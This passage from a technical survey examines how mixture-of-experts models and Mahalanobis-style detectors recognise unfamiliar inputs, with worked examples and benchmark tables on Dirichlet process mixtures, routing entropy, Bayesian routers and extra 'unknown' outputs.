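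Under these Gaussians, the density of type $k$ is proportional to $e^{-d_k(x)/2}$, with the same constant for every known type. The weights of the known types are therefore proportional to $\pi_k\,e^{-d_k(x)/2}$, so the router needs no separate training. A detector usually uses the smallest $d_k$ as its score instead of computing the weights. It rejects inputs whose score exceeds a threshold, often set to accept 95% of familiar inputs.

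### A weight for clusters not yet seen

A full set of weights also needs a type prior and a density for type 0, and the Dirichlet process mixture supplies both. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, write its weights as

$$w_k(x) \propto n_k\,q_k(x) \qquad\qquad w_0(x) \propto \alpha\,q_0(x)$$

Here $n_k$ is the size of cluster $k$, and $q_k$ is its predictive density, averaged over the posterior distribution of the cluster's parameters. The prior predictive density, $q_0$, is averaged over their prior distribution instead. As *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) notes, the prior chance of a new cluster, $\alpha/(\alpha+n)$, is always positive, so no amount of training data rules out a new type.

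Averaging over the possible positions of a cluster's centre gives rare types a wider predictive distribution, so a point can lie farther from the centre and still count as familiar. Suppose points have variance 1 around their cluster's centre, and the prior gives the centres a variance of 99. The predictive variance is then 1.02 for a cluster of 60 points, 1.99 for a cluster with one point, and 100 for a cluster with none.

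Take one feature and two known clusters, 60 points around 0 and 39 points around 5, both with a predictive variance of about 1. Set $\alpha = 1$, and let the prior predictive be centred on 0 with variance 100. The weights at three inputs are:

| $x$ | Cluster at 0 | Cluster at 5 | New cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| 2.5 | 59.3% | 38.5% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

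At $x = 2.5$, the model splits most of the probability between the two known clusters. At $x = 10$, it assigns nearly all of the probability to the input belonging to neither. These two kinds of uncertainty affect the prediction differently. If both experts give an answer a probability of 0.9 and the fallback prior gives it 0.5, the combined prediction at $x = 2.5$ is 0.89, because the choice between experts hardly matters when they agree. At $x = 10$, the combined prediction is 0.50 regardless of the experts' predictions.

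An ordinary mixture of experts confuses the two. Without the new cluster, the cluster at 5 would take practically all the weight at $x = 10$, so the router would look certain there and uncertain at 2.5. *Don't Collapse Your Features* tested such a router in a five-expert network trained on CIFAR-10, counting an input as unfamiliar when no expert had a large weight. It measured the AUROC, which is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. The router averaged 70.5% across house numbers, new kinds of object and noise. The softmax confidence of an ordinary network, though a flawed measure, reached 86.7%.

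### Choosing α

The constant $\alpha$ matters most for inputs that are neither typical nor remote. At $x = 2.5$, the prior predictive density is more than twice the density of either known cluster (0.039 against 0.018), and with $\alpha = 1$ the new cluster's weight is low only because its prior share is 1%. Raising $\alpha$ to 10 increases the weight from 2% to 18%, and raising it to 99, which means assuming that half of all inputs are unfamiliar, increases it to 69%. At $x = 10$ the weight is above 99% for all three values of $\alpha$. To the right of the cluster at 5, the point where the new cluster takes over moves only from 8.6 to 7.8 when $\alpha$ rises from 1 to 10.

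A common approach is to learn $\alpha$ from the training data. In *dirichletprocess*, a paper on a software package for these models, Ross, Markwick and Tiwari (2026) put a gamma prior on $\alpha$ and update it during fitting. The update depends only on the number of data points and the number of clusters they occupy. The expected number of clusters among $n$ points is approximately $\alpha\log(1+n/\alpha)$. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.92 and a prior share for new types of about 1 in 54,000.

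That estimate reflects the CIFAR-10 makers' choice to include ten classes and doesn't measure how often a deployed classifier will receive an input from an eleventh. The designer still has to assume a value for $\pi_0$.

### Detection scores from the mixture

Taking the logarithm of the odds that an input is familiar separates $\alpha$ from everything else:

$$\log\frac{1-w_0(x)}{w_0(x)} = \log\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k\,\frac{q_k(x)}{q_0(x)} \;-\; \log\alpha$$

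Linderman and colleagues use the first term on the right, up to a constant, as a detection score, with $\log\alpha$ as the threshold. They also prove that this score is closely related to an existing detector, the relative Mahalanobis distance, which is $d_0 - \min_k d_k$, where $d_0$ is the squared distance from the centre of all the training features, scaled by their overall spread. When the clusters share a covariance, have many points each and lie far apart compared with their width, the mixture's score is close to half the relative distance plus a constant. The gap is at most about $\log K$ and arises when several clusters fit the input equally well, because the mixture adds up the evidence from all of them while the detector uses only the closest.

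They tested several versions on OpenOOD, a benchmark that pairs each training set with "near" sets of similar images and "far" sets of very different ones. A ResNet-18 supplied 512 features for the two CIFAR datasets, and a vision transformer supplied 768 for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, first for the near sets and then for the far sets.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
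|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.4 / 91.8 | 80.3 / 78.9 | 75.8 / 86.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 85.4 / 90.2 | 58.9 / 69.3 | 79.0 / 92.6 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 89.8 / 92.4 | 80.2 / 83.0 | 80.0 / 92.6 |
| Mixture, one shared covariance | 89.8 / 92.4 | 80.2 / 83.0 | 79.3 / 92.7 |
| Mixture, a full covariance per class | 90.6 / 93.5 | 79.2 / 81.2 | 70.7 / 86.3 |
| Mixture, only variances per class, scaled together | 88.3 / 90.7 | 78.1 / 79.3 | 81.0 / 90.7 |

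With a flat $q_0$, the mixture ranks inputs almost exactly as the plain Mahalanobis distance does, but with a $q_0$ fitted to all the training features, it ranks them as the relative distance does. On the near sets for CIFAR-100, that raises the AUROC from 58.9% to 80.2%, so a flat density, the simplest choice for type 0, seems to be a poor one in feature space. The relative distance probably does better because most of the 512 directions contribute only noise, which affects $d_0$ and $d_k$ alike and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

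The cancellation can also remove the evidence that an input is unfamiliar. Suppose there are two features, and two equally common types centred on (0, 0) and (5, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The types differ only horizontally, so the overall vertical spread is also 1. An input at (0, 50) is fifty standard deviations from the nearest centre. Its $d_1$ is 2,500 and its $d_0$ is 2,500.9. The difference of 0.9 is the same as at the centre of the first type, so the relative distance scores this input as perfectly typical. A $q_0$ with the same overall covariance would leave $w_0$ just as low. To avoid this, $q_0$ has to be wider than the known types in every direction, including those in which they don't differ. Linderman and colleagues found that the shared-covariance mixture did better on ImageNet when they based the prior on the covariance of all the data instead of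 the class centres alone, which widens $q_0$ in this way.

Separate covariances for each class are more realistic, since the covariances of ImageNet classes differed by more than sampling noise would explain. But a full covariance matrix for 768 features has 295,296 distinct entries, and ImageNet has at most 1,300 training images per class. The model with full covariances overfitted, even though a shared prior pulled the matrices towards their average, and its AUROC on near images fell to 70.7%. The version that fits only variances had the highest AUROC on near images, at 81.0%, but it correctly classified 76.5% of familiar images, compared with 80.4% for the shared covariance.

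The AUROC depends only on how a score ranks inputs, so none of these figures tests whether $w_0$ is accurate as a probability. Changing $\alpha$ shifts the log-odds of every input by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged. A mixture could therefore reach 93% with $\alpha$ wrong by a factor of a thousand. That error matters once a model uses $w_0$ to average predictions.

### Gaussian process experts with and without an input density

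For regression, the experts in such a mixture are often Gaussian processes, which fit a smooth function to the data and revert to a prior mean away from it. Gadd, Wade and Boukouvalas (2019), in *Enriched Mixtures of Gaussian Process Experts*, built one that models the inputs too. Their main aim was to avoid having too many experts. When inputs have many dimensions, similarity between inputs dominates the clustering, and a plain Dirichlet process mixture breaks the data into many small clusters. Each expert then has little data, and its predictions become needlessly uncertain. Their model instead lets one expert cover several patches of input space. Its weights are

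$$w_0(x) \propto \alpha\,h(x) \qquad\quad w_j(x) \propto n_j\left[\frac{a_j}{a_j+n_j}\,h(x) + \sum_{l}\frac{n_{jl}}{a_j+n_j}\,h_{jl}(x)\right]$$

where $h$ is the prior predictive density of the inputs, $h_{jl}$ is the density of patch $l$ of expert $j$, $n_{jl}$ is the number of training points in that patch, and $a_j$ controls how readily expert $j$ takes on a new patch. A new expert's predicted mean is simply the prior mean.

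The new expert's weight therefore rises as $x$ leaves the known patches, but it doesn't approach 1. Each known expert also has a term in $h(x)$, because a relation the model has already learned between input and answer might also hold in a new patch. With clusters of 60 and 39 points and all the constants set to 1, the new expert's weight approaches 0.34 far from the data, and the known experts share the rest. They are Gaussian processes, so each predicts roughly its own average answer there. The model's prediction therefore falls between those averages and the overall prior, which is a reasonable guess only if new regions tend to behave like old ones.

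*Regime-Adaptive Bayesian Optimization via Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar mixture to decide which experiment to run next in an expensive search. Each expert covers one regime, such as a family of molecules. The model has no input density, so a new $x$ alone cannot change the weight Bayes' rule gives each regime. In the exact prediction, a new regime has weight $\alpha/(n+\alpha)$ everywhere, where $n$ is the number of observations. With 99 observations and $\alpha = 1$, this weight is 1% both in the middle of the data and a thousand units away.

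Zhang and colleagues noticed the related problem that regimes with no relevance at $x$ blur the prediction there. In practice they divide each weight by $\sigma_k(x)$, the standard deviation of that regime's prediction, and rescale. The weights then depend on the input, but this does little for unfamiliar inputs. Suppose every regime has a standard deviation of 1 away from its data, and the regime with 60 observations has one of 0.1 close to its own. The new regime's weight is then 0.16% close to those observations and rises back to 1% far from all of them. The rule also favours overconfident regimes, since a regime that halves its standard deviation without justification doubles its weight. A schedule raises $\alpha$ as the search proceeds, but more slowly than the data accumulate. $\alpha$ is 0.43 at step 100 and 0.72 at step 500, so the new regime's share still falls, from about 0.4% to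 0.14%.

This hardly matters for the search itself, because each Gaussian process becomes less certain away from its own data, whatever the weights are. The method found a shape for a 15-carbon molecule with an energy of 8.05 kcal/mol, compared with 13.36 for the best competing method. But its weight for a new regime cannot indicate whether an input is unfamiliar.

### Densities in many dimensions

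With hundreds of features, small errors in a density multiply. Points drawn from a 512-dimensional Gaussian have squared Mahalanobis distances of about 512, give or take 32. If an input deviates from the centre by 5% more than usual in every direction, its squared distance is about 564, and its density is lower by a factor of roughly $10^{11}$. Making the prior predictive 10% wider in every direction lowers its density at the centre by a factor of about $10^{21}$. Weights built from such densities are nearly always close to 0 or 1, so they can rank inputs well and still be useless as probabilities. The transition that was gradual in the one-feature example is abrupt in 512 dimensions, and its position depends on details of the Gaussians that nobody has checked. Linderman and colleagues note that features are not guaranteed to be Gaussian within each class.

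One remedy is to reduce the number of features first. *Uncertainty-Aware Continual Learning for Open-World Intent Discovery Under an evolving Label Space* (2026), which looks for new kinds of user request, uses principal component analysis (PCA) to keep only the directions that account for 95% of the variance in its features. It then fits a Dirichlet process mixture with a fixed maximum number of clusters. To judge how well inputs fit, it uses thresholds based on the median, which outliers barely affect. It accepts a new cluster as a new type of request only once enough examples support it. Waiting for a group of similar inputs is safer than judging each one alone, but it gives no prediction for the first member of the group.

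PCA keeps the directions in which familiar inputs vary most, which may not be the directions in which unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026), a large comparison of detectors, found that projecting the features with PCA improved several detectors, and that the features themselves largely determine how well detection works.

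### How training shapes the features

Nothing in classification training makes a network keep information that doesn't help it tell the classes apart. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, argue that this is most damaging when all the training images come from one domain, such as microscope slides of tissue. The traits that identify an image as a slide are the same for every class, so the training loss doesn't preserve them, and regularisation tends to remove them. In the extreme case, a satellite photograph can get the same features as a slide, and no distance computed from those features can separate them.

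They illustrate this with a linear model. Let the label be $y = \pm 1$ and the input $x = y\,a + s$, where $a$ is the direction that separates the classes and $s$ is variation unrelated to the label. With a penalty on large weights, the best linear features respond only to $a$. Shifting the input at right angles to $a$, by any amount, does not change these features.

They trained networks on eight single-domain datasets, including images of tissue, satellite views, food and yoga poses, and withheld about a third of the classes in each. On six of the datasets, a ResNet-50's features varied in only about as many directions as there were training classes, although 2,048 were available. The table shows how often, on average across the eight datasets, a Mahalanobis detector wrongly flagged familiar images when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

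| Features | Images from a new domain | New classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 32.0% | 80.8% |
| ResNet-50, guided by a teacher | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| DINOv2, not trained on the dataset | 1.1% | 81.2% |

DINOv2 is a general-purpose vision model trained on a wide variety of unlabelled images. Its features separate domains almost perfectly but do badly on withheld classes. In the guided version, the ResNet-50 also learned to predict the part of DINOv2's features that does not distinguish the training classes. This roughly halved the false alarms for new domains, with little change in classification accuracy on most datasets. The method uses no examples labelled as unfamiliar, but DINOv2's own training data probably included many of the "new" domains. Yang and colleagues added chest X-rays to the test images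 to check performance on a domain outside that data. Even with guidance, a detector that catches 95% of images from withheld classes raises a false alarm on most familiar images, a problem Yang and colleagues call largely unsolved.

If training discards useful variation, pulling each class into a tighter cluster might make unfamiliar inputs harder to recognise. *Don't Collapse Your Features* tests this with CenterLoss, a penalty on the distance between an image's features and the centre of its class. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 93.7% with the penalty and 94.8% without it. This is weak evidence, because the comparison used a single random seed, and over five seeds the version with the penalty had a standard deviation of 0.85 points. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026), by contrast, reports that a loss based on the Mahalanobis distance, which also keeps clusters compact,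 helped make the classifier less confident on atypical features. That method also trains on artificial outliers, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

The same study supports taking features from more than one layer. Early layers of a network respond to texture and colour, which later layers may discard. Using the last layer alone, rather than with an earlier one, lowered the average AUROC from 93.7% to 92.7%, again with one seed. Ziomek and colleagues also found that intermediate layers improved the Mahalanobis signal in deeper networks. The study's headline comparison, 94.8% for its full method against 67.9% for a plain Mahalanobis detector, is less informative because the plain detector used a network with only 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Linderman and colleagues measured 85% to 90% for the plain detector on networks with about 95% accuracy. The full method also passes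 its distances through a small network trained on noise and 5,000 images of house numbers, so it needs examples of unfamiliar inputs. The house numbers seem to have added little, since a version trained on noise alone scored 93.8%, against 93.7% for the matching version trained on both.

The simplest and best-supported improvement is to scale every feature vector to length 1 before fitting the Gaussians. In Kim and Yoon's tests, this raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector from 66.9% to 82.8% on CIFAR-100, and from 80.2% to 87.8% on ImageNet, averaged over three networks. Their own method adds a term for how much an input's distances to the different classes vary. A familiar image tends to be close to one class and about equally far from all the others, while an unfamiliar one tends to be at a similar distance from every class. They tuned the strength of this term on a validation set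 of unfamiliar images, and it raised the ImageNet figure to 88.6%. Even with the term, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images still accepts 45% of unfamiliar ones.

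## Can a learned router notice unfamiliar inputs?

Most mixtures of experts compute their weights with a learned router, a small network that is often one linear layer and a softmax, rather than from densities. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses such a router. The paper sorts the training classes into groups, gives each group an expert, and trains the router to predict an image's group. During training, the router never receives an image from outside these groups, so it isn't trained to give such an image any particular weights.

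Researchers have still tried to use learned routers to detect unfamiliar inputs. Some measure how evenly the router spreads its weights across experts, some treat its scores as uncertain, and others add an output for "unknown".

### Reading unfamiliarity from the weights

The usual measure of spread is the entropy of the weights:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\,\log w_k(x)$$

The entropy of the router's weights is zero when one expert has all the weight and $\log K$ when all $K$ experts have equal weight. One proposal is to treat high entropy as a sign that an input is unfamiliar.

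A linear router's entropy can be low for an unfamiliar input and high for a familiar one, as it was for the two clusters in the previous section, because it depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between types. Suppose a router for two makes of scanner uses one feature $a$, which is near −2 for the first make and near 2 for the second, and its score for the second make minus its score for the first is $2a$. If an X-ray from an unknown make has $a = 10$, the router gives the second expert nearly all the weight, so the entropy is close to zero. If a familiar X-ray that either expert can read has $a = 0$, the router gives each expert a weight of 0.5, and the entropy is at its maximum of 0.69.

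Two studies of driving scenes tested the idea on networks that label every pixel of an image. Lee, Shin and Park (2026), in *Unseen Data Detection using Routing Entropy in Mixture-of-Experts for Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced one block near the end of such a network with eight experts and a router that selects two of them. They trained the network on 20,000 daytime images from a driving simulator and tested it on five kinds of unfamiliar image. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for routing entropy, the entropy of the network's output probabilities, and the sum of the two.

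| Unfamiliar images | Routing entropy | Output entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 98.4 | 86.0 | 99.5 |
| Heavy fog | 79.2 | 95.6 | 93.6 |
| Blur | 80.5 | 80.7 | 89.1 |
| Random black pixels | 93.2 | 72.4 | 96.0 |
| Real photographs | 99.6 | 89.7 | 100.0 |

Routing entropy separated real photographs from simulated images almost perfectly, but it did much worse than output entropy in fog. A threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted 32% of the foggy ones. Together with an AUROC of 79%, this implies that the accepted foggy images tended to have lower routing entropy than ordinary daytime images, meaning that the router's weights were unusually concentrated, as in the scanner example. Lee and colleagues do not explain why routing responds to some changes and not to others.

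In *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues (2025) used complete predictors as experts instead of blocks inside a layer. This is closer to the design that falls back on a prior. They trained one expert on 6,132 highway images and another on 6,132 urban images, froze both, and trained a router on the combined set. They compared 2,842 familiar test images with 1,421 images of scenes absent from the training data. The entropy of the router's weights was almost the same for both groups.

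The experts' predictions were more informative than the weights. On the unfamiliar scenes, the entropy of the mixture's combined prediction gave better calibration on most measures than a plain average of the two experts did. Pavlitska and colleagues also measured disagreement, which is the entropy of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the experts' own predictions. They counted an image patch as a success if the model was accurate and certain, or inaccurate and uncertain, and summarised the success rate over all thresholds. On corrupted images, the mixture scored 93.2% with disagreement as the uncertainty measure, against 78.0% for the plain average. With entropy, the two were about level, at 79.0% and 79.5%. The plain average often had better ECE on these images.

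Checking for disagreement will miss cases where two experts make the same confident mistake. Adding more experts may not help much. In a separate test, Pavlitska and colleagues combined two, five or ten experts that learned the same task from different random starting points. The NLL was 0.159 with two experts and 0.157 with ten, while a plain average of ten experts reached 0.156.

### Does routing add anything to the outputs?

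In four of Lee and colleagues' five tests, adding routing entropy to output entropy improved detection, which suggests that routing contains extra information. Researchers often check this by training a small model, called a probe, to predict whether the main model's answer is right. If the probe does better with routing data than with the outputs alone, they often conclude that routing adds information about errors.

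Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) show in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* that a probe can appear to gain from routing data even when the data add no information beyond the network's confidence. They took six trained image networks and kept the real confidences and routing entropies for each image. They replaced the record of which answers were right with random draws whose probabilities depended only on the confidence, so routing could not add anything. A neural-network probe still appeared to gain from the routing data in 308 of 600 trials.

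The false gains arose because the software chose the final version of each probe by its accuracy on held-out data, while the comparison used negative log-likelihood (NLL). On average, selecting by accuracy kept the version of the confidence-only probe from after 18 passes through the data, whereas selecting by NLL would have kept the version from after 56. The earlier version gave poor probabilities, which made the probe with routing data look better. When the team selected versions by NLL from the same training runs, the false gains fell from 50 in 120 trials to none. In a second implementation, replacing the routing data with random noise produced false gains in 80 of 120 trials, compared with 83 for the real data.

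The corrected comparison has the opposite weakness and can miss a real signal. When Liang and colleagues planted a weak one in the routing data of two models, the comparison missed it in all 20 trials on each. A more elaborate test found it in about half of the trials. This test compares the real routing data with data reassigned among images in a way that approximately preserves the relation between routing and outputs. With the real record of right and wrong answers, it found repeated evidence of extra information in five of 22 groups of models. None of the five met a further requirement that the routing data beat random noise.

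The audit doesn't overturn the driving results, because it covers errors on familiar images and only two of its 22 groups are mixtures of experts. Lee and colleagues also added two entropies without training a probe, so the fault the audit found cannot explain their gains. But the audit weakens the evidence from probes, and neither mixture-of-experts group was among the five with repeated evidence.

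All of this work uses routing entropy only to rank inputs, so a foggy scene's entropy does not affect the model's prediction for it. To use the entropy in a fallback, a designer would have to convert it into a weight $w_0$, which requires examples of unfamiliar inputs. The weight would also confuse inputs that no expert fits with inputs that several experts fit, as the entropy does.

### Putting a distribution over the router's scores

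A Bayesian router replaces each fixed score with a range of plausible scores, which is meant to widen on unfamiliar inputs. *Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) applies this to the mixture-of-experts blocks inside language models, where a router scores $N$ experts for every token.

In the main version, the ordinary router first computes its vector of scores, $\ell$. A small added network reads the same token and outputs a correction $\Delta\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The scores then follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\ell + \Delta\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which lets the scores of similar experts rise and fall together. The model draws several score vectors from this distribution, applies the softmax to each, and averages the results. It then uses the experts with the highest average weights, as an ordinary router would.

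Training maximises the expected log-likelihood of the answer minus a penalty for departing from a prior over scores. The prior is a Gaussian centred on the ordinary router's scores, with variance 1 for each expert, so the penalty is proportional to

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma + \lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2 - N - \log\lvert\Sigma\rvert\bigr)$$

The penalty is zero when the correction is zero and $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix. It therefore pulls the model towards the ordinary router with a little noise, which does not help when the ordinary router is confidently wrong. If one of two experts has a logit 10 higher than the other's, its weight is 0.99995 without the noise and 0.9999 with it. The added network can output a larger variance, but it learns when to do so from familiar tokens, so its behaviour on unfamiliar ones is also extrapolation.

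A version that needs less computation divides all the scores by a temperature that a small network computes for each token, then samples experts using the resulting weights. Low temperatures are penalised, which pushes every weight towards $1/N$. Li and Wicker describe this even split as the right state for unfamiliar or ambiguous tokens.

An even split among experts is a prior over experts, not the prior over answers that a fallback requires. If three experts, each a complete predictor, give a diagnosis probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 on an unfamiliar X-ray, weighting them equally gives 0.98, however rare the disease is.

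Li and Wicker tested the method on multiple-choice questions with three language models of 2.7 to 16 billion parameters. The table shows the ECE and then the NLL on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. All three models had trained on questions from the same source. The middle column shows results for dropout, an older method that randomly switches off parts of the router.

| Model | Ordinary router | Dropout | Gaussian scores |
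|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 0.252 / 1.38 | 0.037 / 0.650 | 0.015 / 0.652 |
| Qwen | 0.127 / 1.37 | 0.064 / 0.982 | 0.014 / 0.694 |
| DeepSeek | 0.168 / 1.12 | 0.103 / 0.729 | 0.054 / 0.447 |

The calibration gains are large, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On Granite, dropout achieved nearly the same NLL, so much of the benefit there seems to come from randomness in the routing. The gains were also measured on familiar questions, so they are not evidence about calibration on unfamiliar ones.

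Granite was trained on OpenBookQA, and several signals were then tested on how well they separated OpenBookQA questions from those in other datasets. The total variance of the Gaussian scores had an average AUROC of 74.9%, compared with 65.2% for the entropy of the ordinary router. It scored 84.4% against 67.9% on medical questions, and 83.4% against 68.3% on law questions. It gave no gain on the most similar dataset, easy school science questions, where it scored 60.9% against 61.2%.

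The learned temperature detected unfamiliar questions barely better than chance, with an average AUROC of 50.9%. If the router had moved towards its even split on these questions, the temperature should have been higher for law and medicine than for OpenBookQA. It wasn't, so the intended return to the prior apparently didn't happen. The entropy of the weights after dividing by the temperature was a better signal, with an AUROC of 74.3%.

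Bayesian routing changes the prediction by changing which experts contribute and by how much. It can't move the prediction towards a chosen prior over answers, and the variance used to detect unfamiliar questions isn't used to answer them.

### Asking each expert how uncertain it is

The time-series system of Toure and colleagues has no trained router and instead weights experts by how uncertain each one is on the new data relative to its own training data. Each expert is an encoder, a network that turns a stretch of a time series into features. Its parameters have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. To measure an expert's uncertainty, the system samples several sets of parameters from this distribution, encodes the same input with each set, and takes the standard deviation of the features.

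Across eight datasets, the ratios of new to old uncertainty generally rose as the data became less like an expert's training data, although the ratios for an expert trained on sound recordings levelled off early. If every expert's ratio were far above 1, that would be a reason to trust none of them, but the rescaled weights wouldn't show it.

Toure and colleagues compared this rule with one that picks experts by how closely a new dataset's summary statistics, such as the mean and autocorrelation, match those of each expert's training data. Both rules chose three of 17 experts for each of seven new datasets. The mean squared error was 0.3976 with uncertainty and 0.4062 with statistical distance, a 2% difference, and neither rule was better on every dataset. Uncertainty improved calibration more consistently. The average ECE was 0.072, compared with 0.086 for statistical distance, and intervals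 designed to contain 90% of outcomes contained 89.0%, compared with 82.3%.

Ranking the experts matters less than these figures suggest. Four experts picked at random from the eight least uncertain had a mean squared error of 0.379, slightly better than the 0.390 of the four least uncertain. Four picked at random from the whole collection had 0.509. Uncertainty seems to be useful for excluding unsuitable experts but not much help in ranking the rest. That would be enough for a type 0, which depends only on whether any expert is suitable. The rule changes the forecast only by choosing among experts.

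### An extra output for "unknown"

The most direct approach is to give a classifier or router one more output and train it to respond to outliers, which are inputs from outside the known types. The softmax probability of this output seems usable directly as $w_0$. An older method, outlier exposure, trains a network to have low confidence on unrelated data without adding an output.

What the extra output learns depends on which outliers it receives and how many. Suppose outliers make up a share $\rho_0$ of the training data and have density $q_{\text{out}}$, while known type $k$ makes up a share $\rho_k$ and has density $q_k$. A flexible network with enough data learns the odds

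$$\frac{w_0(x)}{1-w_0(x)} = \frac{\rho_0\,q_{\text{out}}(x)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_k\,q_k(x)}$$

Bayes' rule gives these odds of type 0 if the distribution of the training outliers replaces $q_0$ and their share of the training data replaces $\pi_0$. The designer has chosen both, perhaps without realizing it.

The share of outliers in the training data is easy to correct for. If half of the training data were outliers but only 1% of inputs in use are, dividing the odds that an input is an outlier by 99 turns an output of 0.9 into a weight of about 0.08. The choice of training outliers is harder to fix. When an input resembles neither the known types nor the training outliers, both densities are close to zero and the training data don't determine their ratio, so the network's output depends on how it extrapolates.

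#### Why a linear output cannot surround the data

A linear extra output extrapolates badly. Add a second feature, $b$, to the scanner example, so that the two known makes lie around $(-2, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$. Let the scores of the known makes be $-a$ and $a$. Suppose the training outliers lie around $(0, 8)$, and the network learns a score of $b - 4$ for "unknown". The softmax gives these weights:

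| Input $(a, b)$ | Make 1 | Make 2 | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), familiar | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.002 |
| (0, 8), a training outlier | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| (0, 40) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (40, 40) | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| (40, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, −40) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The extra "unknown" output works on the training outliers and on anything farther out in the same direction. But it gets almost no weight at $(40, 0)$, which is twenty times as far from the origin as a typical familiar input. Far from the data, the output that rises fastest in a given direction gets the largest weight, and here "unknown" rises fastest in only a quarter of all directions.

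More varied outliers would not solve this. The difference between two linear scores is linear, so if "unknown" scores higher than make 2 at both ends of a line segment, it also scores higher everywhere in between. A linear "unknown" output that correctly wins at $(-40, 0)$ and $(40, 0)$ must therefore also win at $(2, 0)$, which is an error because that point is in the middle of the familiar data.

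A curved score for "unknown" removes the problem because it exceeds the other scores far away in every direction. For example, $\tfrac{1}{2}(a^2+b^2) - 5$ is −3 at $(2, 0)$, where make 2 scores 2, and 795 at $(40, 0)$, where make 2 scores 40. The Gaussian densities of the previous section lead to scores of this kind. A network can also bend the features so that a linear output on top of them encloses the data, but it has to learn to do so.

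In *BaCOUn*, an early attempt to teach a network to notice unfamiliar inputs, Guénais, Vamvourellis and colleagues (2020) found that ordinary training does not produce the features needed to do this. They trained one network to predict class labels and another to predict both the labels and whether a point was an outlier. A simple classifier could recognise outliers from the second network's features but not from the first's.

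One method generates its own outliers. It trains a normalising flow, an invertible network that maps the data to a simple cloud of points, then samples points at the edge of the cloud and maps them back. The mapped points lie just outside the training data on all sides. A classifier learns to separate them from the known classes, and a Bayesian logistic regression on its features makes the predictions. On two-dimensional toy data, the uncertainty rose in every direction away from the data, much as it does with a Gaussian process.

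The prediction also changes, because the model averages over many plausible class boundaries that disagree far from the data. But the posterior over those boundaries determines the prediction there, rather than a fallback that someone chose. The other tests were small and used data on wine quality and handwritten digits. Placing outliers on every side of the data becomes much harder as the number of dimensions grows.

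#### Outliers unlike the training ones

*MARVEL* shows how far outlier training can generalize to new kinds of outlier. Its "Outlier Expert" is a single linear layer on the features of a medical image network. It learns from batches that are half medical images and half everyday photographs from ImageNet. The table compares the full system's AUROC, in per cent, with that of plain outlier exposure when the known images are photographs of the retina. The full system's score also includes the extra outputs of three classifiers, so the gain does not come from the Outlier Expert alone.

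| Unfamiliar images | MARVEL | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 100.0 | 92.7 |
| Cross-sectional scans of the retina | 100.0 | 89.0 |
| Ultra-wide-field retinal images | 99.9 | 49.8 |
| Corrupted retinal photographs | 95.8 | 68.8 |
| Retinal diseases absent from training | 59.9 | 53.6 |

MARVEL's training carried over to detecting new kinds of image, even another kind of retinal photograph, but hardly at all to detecting new diseases. A threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs also accepted 91% of those with an unseen disease. A network can tell everyday photographs from retinal ones by colour and layout, but a retina with an unseen disease has the usual colour and layout. Detecting new diseases probably requires training on outliers that differ from the familiar images in similarly subtle ways.

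Some of the ultra-wide-field images may show diseases the model has learned to recognize. Falling back on the prior for those images would discard useful information, as it would for the fracture on an X-ray from an unknown make of scanner.

MARVEL avoids the issue by using the score only to rank images. To classify an image, it drops each classifier's "unknown" output, rescales the remaining class probabilities to sum to one, and averages them, so an image with an outlier score of 0.99 can still receive a confident diagnosis.

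#### Training without outside outliers

Some systems take their outliers from the training set. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, each expert's extra output learns from the other experts' classes, in equal number to its own. Images from those classes are much closer to the expert's own images than unrelated photographs would be. But the extra output only learns how the known groups differ, and a new kind of bird may look more like an expert's own birds than like any other group.

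Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Socrates Loss*, train an "unknown" class with no outliers at all. For an image whose correct class is $y$, the loss is

$$-(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\,\bigl[\,t\,\log p_y + \beta\,(1-t)\,\log p_u\,\bigr], \qquad \beta = \max_{k\neq y} p_k - p_u$$

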